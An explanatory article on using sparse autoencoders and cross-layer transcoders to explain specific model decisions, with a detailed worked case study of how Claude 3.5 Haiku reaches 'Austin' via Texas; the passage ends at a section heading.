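# Using a model's internal sparse features to explain a specific decision

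## What sparse features are and what an explanation of a decision must show

A sparse feature is a direction in a neural network's internal activity that is active on only a few inputs and often appears to stand for something a person can name, such as an apostrophe, a surname or a legal term. Researchers find these directions by training a second, much simpler network on the first network's activity. This technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a model computes its outputs. In 2023 researchers used it on small language models. A year later Anthropic used it on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI used it on GPT-4 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

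Much of the interest in sparse features comes from wanting to know why a model made a specific decision, such as turning down a loan application or refusing a question. If the model's internal state at that moment can be broken down into a few dozen named concepts, the list may explain the decision. But a feature can be active without affecting the output, its name can be wrong, and much of what drove the output can be missing from the list.

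### Activations, layers and the output score

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes a list of numbers called the activation, which has 512 numbers in one of the small models from early work. The activation passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, each layer adds to these numbers the outputs of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the information at one position.

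activation after a layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses that the activation at any layer is the starting list of numbers plus everything earlier components have added. A researcher can therefore separate it into those contributions.

After the last layer, the model compares the final activation with one stored direction for each token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a logit, which is that token's score for coming next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. When a question has two possible answers, it is convenient to use the difference between their logits. If the logit for "yes" exceeds the logit for "no" by 3, then "yes" gets about 95% of their combined probability.

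### Why researchers looked past single neurons

Each number inside an MLP is the output of one neuron. Some neurons track a single concept, but many others respond to several unrelated ones. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) discusses a neuron that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Shu and colleagues cite one in a language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They are a poor basis for explaining a decision, because knowing that the second neuron was active, for example, doesn't show which of its four meanings mattered, if any did.

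In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed a reason why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature gets a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. They called this superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This interference stays low as long as each feature is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then rarely active together.

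The smallest case of superposition stores two features, f₁ and f₂, each either 0 or 1, in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. The value of h is 1 when only f₁ is on and −1 when only f₂ is on. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through this case and show that the reading fails only when both features are on, because h is then 0, just as it is when both are off. If each feature is on 1% of the time, independently of the other, both are on for one in 10,000 inputs.

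Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn arrangements of this kind. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on made-up data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition.

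### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features are directions and outnumber the neurons, finding them means finding a large set of directions of which a few at a time add up to the activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns such a set from examples. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained early ones on activations from the Pythia family of small models. In its general form an SAE takes an activation h and encodes it as a much longer list z:

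z = ReLU(E h + a)

The matrix E has one row per feature. ReLU turns every negative result into zero, and the surviving positive numbers state how active each feature is. The SAE then decodes, which means that it tries to rebuild the activation from the active features alone:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and together the m directions form the dictionary. (The terms a and b are constants that the SAE learns along with the rest.) Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small, while the language model itself stays unchanged:

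loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises feature activity. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every z and lengthening every d to match. The penalty also lowers the values of features that should be strongly active. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps the k largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero. Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for k.

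In every variant, the rebuilt activation ĥ never quite equals the original h. The difference, e = h − ĥ, is the reconstruction error, which contains whatever the dictionary missed. The loss has no term for human concepts or for what the model later does with the activation. Many of the directions are recognisable, but this is an empirical finding, and it does not show that the model uses them.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky (2024) developed transcoders for tracing computation. A transcoder has the same two halves as an SAE, but it takes an MLP's input and is trained to reproduce the MLP's output. Its features therefore stand in for a step of the computation, while an SAE's features describe the state at one point. Both kinds of dictionary can be large. For example, each transcoder in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) has 163,840 features.

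### How a feature gets its label

The directions an SAE finds come without names. To name one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and look for what they have in common, either by eye or with the help of a language model. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read samples of text that activated a feature and write a description. They tested the description by having a language model use it alone to predict how active the feature would be on other samples. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance.

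They printed the results for the first five features of one dictionary in arbitrary order, which is more informative than a hand-picked selection. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, and a description that combined the number 5 with some names and nouns scored 0.57. Surnames and other parts of names scored 0.33, legal terms and court cases 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. On average the features still beat single neurons and several standard mathematical decompositions, though the advantage shrank in later layers and had nearly vanished in the last. Labels are therefore hypotheses of widely varying quality, and a bad one reads as smoothly as a good one.

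A label can also be correct but too broad. One feature in the same study was active only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Two other features covered the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't". Switching off the first feature lowered the next-token score of "s" more than any other, which fits the apostrophes in "let's" and possessives. The label "apostrophe" describes what activates this feature but omits that it raises the score of "s", and a feature's effect on the output is usually more relevant to explaining a decision.

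### Attribution, ablation and steering

Researchers can estimate what a feature did on a given input either by calculating its contribution from the numbers in the original run or by changing the feature and rerunning the model.

Attribution is the calculation. In its simplest form, the contribution of feature i to an output score is

attribution = zᵢ × (g · dᵢ)

where g, the gradient, records how fast the score would change as the activation moves in each direction. A feature gets a large attribution if it is strongly active and points in a direction to which the score is sensitive. The attraction is speed. Barez and colleagues describe a version that scores every connection in a network from three passes through the model, where a test by intervention needs a separate run for each connection. The weakness is that a gradient describes small changes. It can go wrong when features interact,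 or when the change in question is as large as removing a feature completely.

Ablation is the switching-off of a feature. The researcher sets zᵢ to zero, or to its average value, and lets the rest of the model run. One detail decides whether the result means anything. If the researcher simply replaces the activation h with the SAE's reconstruction minus one feature, the edit also deletes the reconstruction error, and the output may change for that reason alone. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, recommend an edit that leaves the error in place:

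h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here D is the matrix of all feature directions and z′ is the edited list of feature values. If z′ equals z, nothing changes.

In steering, the researcher raises a feature above its natural value, or adds its direction to the activation, and observes how the output changes. Large additions can push the model into internal states that no ordinary input would produce, and its behaviour there may reveal little about its behaviour on the original input.

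In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath write that attributions between features provide hypotheses about the computation, which interventions must then test. Researchers often draw these attributions as a graph for one prompt.

### An invented example

Suppose an online shop uses a model to decide whether a customer may return an item. One customer bought a kettle last week, has the receipt, and has opened the box. The model answers "yes". Its score, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", is the sum of three feature contributions and an error term. All the numbers are invented.

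| Part of the score | Original run | After ablating "recent purchase" |
|---|---|---|
| "Recent purchase" | +3.0 | 0 |
| "Has a receipt" | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| "Box opened" | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Reconstruction error | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +3.0 | +2.0 |

"Recent purchase" has by far the largest attribution. Removing its 3.0 points should lower the score to zero, making "yes" and "no" equally likely. But ablating the feature lowers the score only to 2.0, and the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 88%. This is because "recent purchase" is in an earlier layer and, besides adding to the score, normally suppresses "has a receipt". Without it, the receipt feature rises from 1.0 to 3.0 and offsets most of the loss.

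Both figures are correct. The attribution of 3.0 is the direct contribution with everything else held fixed, and the drop of 1.0 is the total effect when the rest of the model can change in response. Reporting only the attribution would overstate how much the answer depended on the purchase date, and reporting only the drop would make the date look marginal. Ablating "recent purchase" and "has a receipt" together brings the score to −1.0, and the model answers "no". Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that in real models, too, a backup route can make a feature the model uses look dispensable.

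Interventions can mislead in the opposite direction too, as Lamsiyah and colleagues show with a three-number example that builds on an argument by Makelov and others. A model's activation is (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. Its output is the sum of the last two numbers, so it is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the first number does not affect it. A researcher finds a direction that mixes the first and second numbers equally, and copies the value along that direction from A into B. The activation on B becomes (1, 1, 0) and the output rises to 1, the same as on A. The edit looks completely successful, but it left the third number, which alone made the difference in the unedited model, at 0. It raised the output through the second number instead, which the unedited model had at 0 on both inputs.

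### Explaining, detecting and controlling

If a feature tracks whether a film review is positive, an observer might be able to use it to detect positive reviews, an engineer might be able to use it to push the model towards cheerful text, and the model itself might have relied on it when judging a particular review. Lamsiyah and colleagues insist that each of these claims needs different evidence, and much confusion about sparse features comes from treating evidence for one as proof of another.

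To detect a concept, a feature only has to correlate with it. The obvious alternative is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to recognise a concept chosen in advance. Both a probe and a feature can succeed by using information that is in the activation but that the model never uses for the answer in question.

SAE features also compete with other methods for steering a model. On CLaS-Bench, which tests how well researchers can make a model reply in a chosen language, Lamsiyah and colleagues report a score of 84.5 for a direction computed as the difference between average activations, and 42.3 for the equivalent built from SAE features. The two methods acted at different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to the SAE. Steering performance, good or bad, also does not show whether the features describe how the model normally picks a language. Barez and colleagues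 point out that researchers have found a single direction that turns refusals on and off, but that this does not show the direction is the whole of how the model represents refusal, or the only route to it.

### Seven claims behind "the model did this because of that"

Three surveys from 2026 grade the evidence about features in different ways. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank it from weak to strong for each type of claim. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, from information being present in an activation to an account that captures the mechanism. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions, with a formula for each. For a single decision, their criteria reduce to seven claims. These claims are largely independent, so evidence for one cannot replace evidence for another.

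1. The label is right. The test is whether the label predicts the feature's activity on texts that nobody used to write it, including near misses. "Recent purchase" should stay quiet on a message about a recent delivery of something bought a year ago. The label should also fit this feature better than it fits its neighbours in the dictionary.

2. The feature was active here. This is the easiest claim to check, since the value of z is there to read at every token. The reverse inference is unsafe. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that can stay silent on "short", because a narrower feature for that word has taken over its role. An inactive feature does not prove that the model lacked the information.

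3. The feature changed this output. The test is to ablate it on this very input, with the reconstruction error left in place, and to compare the effect with that of ablating random features of similar size. Where a backup is likely, related features have to go together, as with the purchase date and the receipt.

4. The feature carried the influence of the relevant part of the input. Suppose the researcher changes the kettle's purchase date to last year, and the answer flips to "no". If restoring only the old value of "recent purchase" brings the "yes" back, the date plausibly acted through that feature. Cunningham and colleagues ran a test of this type on sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to somebody. They replaced Bob with Vanessa, copied selected feature values from the new sentence into the run on the old one, and measured how closely the model's predictions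 approached those for the new sentence. They needed fewer edits than with a standard decomposition. They chose the features by their average effect over 50 examples, however, which supports a claim about the task more than about any one sentence.

5. Little is left unexplained. The test is to measure the error on the input in question and to check whether the decision survives when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. What counts as little depends on the margin. An error of 0.5 is harmless when the score is 3.0. With a score of 0.3, the named features on their own would have produced the opposite answer. By Barez and colleagues' estimate, a circuit, meaning a set of connected components put forward as the mechanism of a behaviour, typically accounts for 60% to 80% of the variation in that behaviour.

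6. The account predicts what happens when the input changes. The researcher writes down predictions for altered inputs before running them: without the receipt the answer stays "yes", with an older purchase it turns to "no". Shi and colleagues reserve their highest level for accounts that pass such tests on cases to which nobody fitted them. An analysis of one prompt may not get that far. In the joint review introduced by Lindsey and colleagues, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen compare it to the log of a single program run, which can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

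7. Another dictionary would give the same account. Training an SAE involves random choices, and Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, although broader groups of related features hold up better. The test is to redo the analysis with dictionaries from other starts and of other sizes. A dictionary that splits "recent purchase" into several narrower features need not contradict the original account of the kettle. One in which the date plays no part would.

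## A two-step fact: why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin"

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin" at 98% probability. It may get there in two steps, as a person probably would, going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Or it may have seen so many similar sentences in training that it goes straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin" without representing Texas. Both routes produce the same answer, so telling them apart requires examining the model's internal computation.

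*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used this prompt to introduce a new method. The researchers concluded that Haiku does use Texas as an intermediate step, and that a direct shortcut from Dallas also contributes to the answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full and reports general tests of it.

### Features that write to every later layer

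An ordinary transcoder approximates the MLP of a single layer. Researchers can train one for each layer and trace the connections between them, but the resulting paths tend to be long and repetitive because models often amplify the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path in which every feature represented Copenhagen.

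The remedy is the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads the activation at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, so a single feature can replace a chain of near-copies. On an analogy about capitals, the CLT shortened the average path from input to output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

Let h(k) be the activation that enters the MLP at layer k, and y(k) the output of that MLP. The CLT computes its feature values z(k) and its imitation ŷ(k) as follows:

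z(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) h(k))

ŷ(k) = D(1→k) z(1) + D(2→k) z(2) + … + D(k→k) z(k)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. E(k) has one row per feature, as in an SAE, and D(j→k) holds the directions that the features of layer j write into the output of layer k. Training makes this loss small:

loss = Σ ‖y(k) − ŷ(k)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · zᵢ)

As with an SAE, the first part penalises poor imitation, here summed over all layers, and the second penalises feature activity. The list dᵢ joins end to end all the directions that feature i writes, and c is a constant. Because tanh rises steeply and then levels off at 1, the penalty barely increases when a strongly active feature becomes stronger. The penalty therefore roughly counts the active features.

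The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which 235 are active on an average token.

### Matching the model on one prompt

A replacement model is the original model with every MLP swapped for its CLT imitation and the attention layers left alone. It's a rather poor copy, since each layer works from slightly wrong activations and the errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They had removed easy cases, keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. They do not give the same figure for Haiku.

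To explain one particular answer, the researchers need a copy of the model that at least gives that answer, so they build a local replacement model for each prompt, with two corrections. At every layer and token, they calculate the gap y(k) − ŷ(k) and add it back as a constant. These constants appear in the final diagram as error nodes, which influence later features but have no label and no incoming connections. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each other token) and the denominators the model uses to rescale its activations at their values from the original run.

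The local replacement model then reproduces every activation and every output score exactly. The same correction would make any dictionary match, even one made of random directions, so this agreement is not evidence for the explanation. The correction is useful because it makes whatever the features fail to explain visible in the diagram. Because attention is frozen, the diagram can't show why the model attended to "Dallas", though it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence.

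### From edges to a readable graph

Once attention is frozen, the direct influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

A(s→t) = zₛ × w(s→t)

The activation zₛ states how active the source is on this prompt, and the effective weight w(s→t) states how much the target's input rises for each unit of it. The weight comes from following the source's output directions through the frozen model and comparing what arrives with the row of E that belongs to the target:

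w(s→t) = Σ dₛ(k)ᵀ J(k→t) eₜ

The sum runs over the layers between source and target. J(k→t) is the linear map that carries information from layer k to the target's layer and token through the frozen attention and residual connections, and eₜ is the target's row.

A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges, and the feature is active if this total passes its threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 2.5 and receives 1.5 from "Texas", 1.2 from "say a capital", 0.4 from "Dallas" and 0.2 from an error node. The total is 3.3, so the feature is active. Without the edge from "Texas" the total would be 1.8, and without the edge from "say a capital" it would be 2.1, so the feature would be inactive in either case. A graph of sums can therefore represent a step that needs both Texas and the idea of a capital.

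The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute size of each edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If the matrix A now holds these rescaled edges, A² gives the influence along paths of two steps, A³ along paths of three, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

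Pruning keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. For one acronym prompt, 55 nodes remained.

Fifty-odd features with overlapping meanings are hard to follow, so the researchers sort them by hand into groups called supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that covered every case they needed. The simple diagrams in the two papers show these groups, and they depend on a good deal of human judgement.

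### The route through Texas

For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues sorted the features into six main groups. The "capital" group includes four features that are most active on the word itself, and others that respond to the idea of a capital in several languages, for example in a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. The "Texas" group contains features for various topics related to Texas, none of them specific to Dallas or Austin. The "Dallas" and "state" groups contain features activated by those words in the prompt.

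The remaining groups are named for what they make the model output. One "say Austin" feature is most active on landmarks in central Texas, but it matters on this prompt because it raises the score of "Austin". The "say a capital" group is more mixed. One feature promotes US state capitals, and another promotes the capitals of countries, although it is most active on lists of US states and their capitals.

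The graph connects the groups as follows:

- "Dallas", with some help from "state", activates "Texas".
- "Capital" activates "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together raise the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly by activating "say Austin".
- "Dallas" also activates "say Austin" directly, which is the shortcut.

The evidence so far supports claim 2 from the previous section, that the features were active here, but only weakly supports claim 1, that the labels are right. The labels come from reading examples, and naming a whole group "Texas" is a judgement about what its narrower features have in common on this prompt. However, Lindsey and colleagues settled the labels and groups before they measured the effect of any intervention, so they could not fit the names to the results.

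### Inhibiting one group at a time

The graph describes the replacement model. To test whether Haiku works the same way, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited each group of features in turn in Haiku itself, setting the features to −2 times their original values.

| Group inhibited | Most likely continuation |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin" (98%) |
| "Dallas" | "Albany" (34%), "Sacramento" (33%) |
| "Texas" | nothing above 11%; "Austin" at 6% |
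| "Capital" | "Texas" (66%) |
| "Say a capital" | "Texas" (76%) |
| "State" | "Austin" (91%) |

These results fit the graph well. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features makes the model name the wrong state capital, and inhibiting either of the groups concerned with capitals makes it answer "Texas" instead of naming the capital. The activity of the other groups also changed as predicted. Inhibiting "Dallas" reduced "Texas" and "say Austin" to zero and left the rest at 88% or more of their original level.

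This is good evidence for claim 3, that these features changed this output, with a reservation about the size of the effects. Setting a feature to −2 times its value is a harsher edit than switching it off, because it pushes against the answer instead of only removing support for it. Ameisen and colleagues say they choose such strengths case by case, and that setting features to zero is often not enough to change the prediction. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also usually try a range of layers and report the one with the largest effect. The figures in the table are therefore better evidence of what each group does than of how much the original answer depended on it.

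### Why some of these results could not have failed

Part of the agreement between graph and experiment comes from the experiment's design. A CLT feature writes to many layers, so a researcher inhibiting it must choose how far the edit should extend. Ameisen and colleagues use a method they call constrained patching. They calculate the altered MLP outputs in advance for every layer up to a chosen point, hold them at those values, and let the model run freely only after that point, except that the attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

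Inside the held range of layers, the edit can change a later feature only through the direct connection from the edited feature, and the graph's edge weight comes from that same connection. If the "Texas" features read from a layer inside the range, inhibiting "Dallas" must lower them by the amount the graph predicts, so a drop would only confirm the graph's arithmetic.

If the graph has A exciting B, B exciting C, and C raising the score of a word, then editing A changes B automatically, and the real test is whether C and the word also respond. The model's own MLPs are running again by that stage, and they may compensate for the edit or may never have contained the indirect link. This is why Lindsey and colleagues treat effects on the model's actual output as the most important check. Anyone can also read the output word without relying on a feature label. The appearance of "Albany" and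 "Sacramento" in place of "Austin" is thus much stronger evidence than the fall of the "Texas" group to zero.

### Replacing Texas with California

If Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step, then replacing it with another state should produce that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". The graph had the same shape, with "California" and "say Sacramento" in the corresponding positions. On the Dallas prompt, they then inhibited the "Texas" group and switched on the California features from the Oakland prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with 97% probability. They repeated this with four other places, two of which were not modern countries or states.

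| Features inserted in place of "Texas" | Found on a prompt about | Strength | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | "Sacramento" (97%) |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | "Atlanta" (78%) |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | "Victoria" (92%) |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | "Beijing" (66%) |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | "Constantinople" (93%) |

These swaps are the strongest evidence in this case. Inhibiting features could make "Austin" less likely just by disrupting the model, but disruption alone is unlikely to produce "Atlanta" for Georgia and "Victoria" for British Columbia. The later layers evidently look up the capital of whatever place the features represent.

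The swaps are evidence for claim 4, that the feature carried the influence of the relevant part of the input, because the answer follows the inserted features even though the prompt still contains "Dallas". They also support the label "Texas" better than reading examples could, because they show that the group functions as a place that has a capital. The evidence for claim 6, that the account predicts what happens when the input changes, is weaker. The Oakland graph shows the same structure, but the researchers found it by tracing the new prompt, not by predicting it from the old one.

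The three places that are not US states needed an edit strength of 8×, while the two states needed 2×. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the non-states fit less naturally into the mechanism active on this prompt. An edit at eight times the usual strength shows what the later layers can do with the Byzantine Empire, but it is less informative about what they do with Texas at its natural level.

### How the method does in general

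A single well-chosen prompt can make a method look better than it is, so the broader measurements by Ameisen and colleagues matter. One is reconstruction error, roughly the share of the variation in the MLP outputs that the features fail to reproduce. It was 21.7% for the largest CLT on Haiku and about 11.5% for the largest on the 18-layer model. These are averages over many texts, so they don't settle whether claim 5, that little remains unexplained, holds for the Dallas prompt, where the error nodes may account for more or less than usual.

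As another check, the researchers took the graphs for 20 prompts, ablated each feature, and measured how much each later feature changed. They then compared these changes with the influences in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that a graph ranked all the effects correctly by size. This is encouraging, but the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative, and some of the agreement was probably guaranteed because the edits covered only three layers at a time.

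The least favourable result comes from a test of the local replacement model as a whole. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small change to it and to the original model, then compared the responses. One layer later, the responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. Over further layers, the directions drifted apart gradually and the sizes diverged drastically. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but if anything they did slightly worse on this test. A two-step route such as the one from Dallas to Austin can span many layers, so the graph alone would be weak evidence for it, and most of the evidence has to come from the swaps.

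### Is the shortcut real?

The direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is the least certain part of the account. It may reflect a memorised association between the two cities, or it may be a side effect of the cross-layer transcoder, whose design favours short routes.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, demonstrates the problem in a small hand-built network. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Its first layer computes the two XORs, and its second layer combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs imitated both layers perfectly without ever activating a feature in the second layer, because its first-layer features wrote the final result directly. Anyone reading the CLT would conclude that the network needs only one step, but the network needs two and fails if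 the second layer can't read the first layer's results.

The penalty causes this. Activating another feature in a later layer increases the penalty a lot, while letting an active feature write to one more layer barely increases it. The penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output directions joined into one vector, so a feature that writes to four layers with a length of 1 in each is penalized for a length of 2, not 4.

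In real models the evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuit. On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, the authors found that nearly all the attribution in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. With a separate transcoder for each layer, attribution built up evenly through the model. Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar on the Copenhagen prompt, where features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other in the per-layer version, but the CLT version does not show this.

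When the authors posted the work on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. The authors disagreed, arguing that two programs can both multiply any pair of numbers correctly and still be different programs, if one uses repeated addition and the other uses the method taught in school. The authors seem to be right about the Austin question, since whether Haiku used Texas is a question about how it got to the answer.

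The tool's bias towards skipping intermediate steps gives little reason to doubt the route through Texas, because the tool found the Texas step anyway and the swaps confirmed it in the model itself. But the bias does make the size of the shortcut hard to judge. The inhibition experiment can't settle this, because setting "Texas" to −2 times its value would overwhelm a modest shortcut as well as remove the main route.

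### A favourable case

This answer is easier to explain than most decisions. The model assigns almost all the probability to a single word. The intermediate step is concrete and has a name, and the researchers knew in advance what it should be. Texas can be replaced with dozens of other places, each with one known capital, so every swap has a clear right answer. Few decisions have such clear alternatives. The preeclampsia diagnosis that the same paper traces, for example, depends on several findings about the patient at once.

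The method can also trace the interesting part of this computation, because it takes place in features passed along by frozen attention rather than in the choice of where to attend. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that the example is a selected success and report that they got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Open tools and other models

In 2025 participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released Circuit Tracer, an open library that draws these graphs for small open models, including Gemma 2 2B. According to the joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia by the time the review came out. Researchers replicated many of the original findings, but the behaviours they found in small models were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

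The computing time and storage that training requires are one reason the work has stayed with small models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, and that one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B takes about 3,844 hours. According to the joint review, the activations for a billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take up over 130 terabytes. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library meant to make such training practical at larger scale. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that also take images, using a separate transcoder for each layer.

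Other researchers have tried to remove human judgement from the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to cluster features with less manual work. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the whole analysis. Their results are particularly useful here because they used no sparse features. They traced a set of similar questions about capitals through the individual MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, recording which input words drove each neuron and which output words it promoted. An algorithm used these records to sort the neurons into 64 clusters, and language models labelled the clusters.

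On the Dallas prompt, this model answers "Austin" with 96.5% probability. When Arora and colleagues set a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Zeroing a cluster that promotes the names of capitals made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability, much as Haiku had. Most other clusters had little effect on their own. Strictly, testing Claim 7, that another dictionary would give the same account, requires a second dictionary on Haiku. Still, the clusters played similar roles in a different model, with different building blocks and without anyone choosing the groups. The match is loose, though, because a cluster that mixes Dallas with Texas can't show that one leads to the other.

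Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, tested that step directly, on many prompts and again without sparse features. They worked with Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers. Their tool assigns each word a direction at each layer, based on how changes at that layer affect the model's later output on average. To replace an old word with a new one, they edit the activation h as follows:

h′ = h − (h · d_old) d_old + s |h · d_old| d_new

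This removes whatever the activation contains along the old word's direction and adds s times as much along the new one. With s set to 4, replacing the state at the position of the city's name, for example Texas with California at "Dallas", made the model give the new state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs. Copying over the entire activation from a prompt about the other city worked about as often, and random edits never worked. The test used only questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 of the 46 about US cities. Most of its errors on the rest named the state instead of the capital, such as "Florida" for Tampa, as one might expect from a model that had completed the first step but not the second.

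From layer 23 onwards, they could also read the state (here, Texas) at the last word of the prompt, just before the model answers, but swapping it there produced the new capital in at most 8% of the US pairs. A researcher who had only looked for "Texas" in the activations would have found it in both positions and could not have known which one the model relied on.

For cities outside the US, the readings at the last word suggested a memorised shortcut, because the capital became readable no later than the country in 77% of cases. But swapping the country at the city's name still redirected the answer 98% of the time.

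## Ordinary prompts on which the same method explains little

Lindsey and colleagues found their graphs satisfying on about a quarter of prompts, including the Dallas prompt. That figure is rough because it rests on their own judgment of what is satisfying. They call their published cases a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools, and say that even on the successful prompts they describe only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

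A failure is also hard to interpret. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku settles on a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, and features for "rabbit" are active at the preceding line break. The paper reports finding such features in about half the poems investigated. In the other half, the model may have written without a plan, or it may have had a plan for which the dictionary had no feature.

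An earlier project by David Udell and his team for SPAR, a mentorship programme in AI safety, had less success explaining individual predictions of GPT-2 small. The team used ordinary SAEs and a gradient-based method of connecting their features. On five prompts, they looked at the feature that contributed most to the next token. In two cases, it matched the token GPT-2 favoured. These were a closing-bracket feature after "Copyright (C" and a "question" feature after "To be or not to be, that is the". The top feature after "Good morning starshine, the Earth says" was one for computer code.

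Even in the two good cases, the earlier features didn't help. Of the three strongest influences on each, two had no clear meaning and one seemed to stand for casual exclamations. The team concluded that features confined to one layer aren't enough for an explanation, and that something like the cross-layer transcoder is necessary. Five prompts are weak evidence for such a general conclusion, but they show that a feature next to the output can have a clear meaning even if its causes don't. The cross-layer transcoder also has this problem, among several others.

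### Why "Sally", and why "B"

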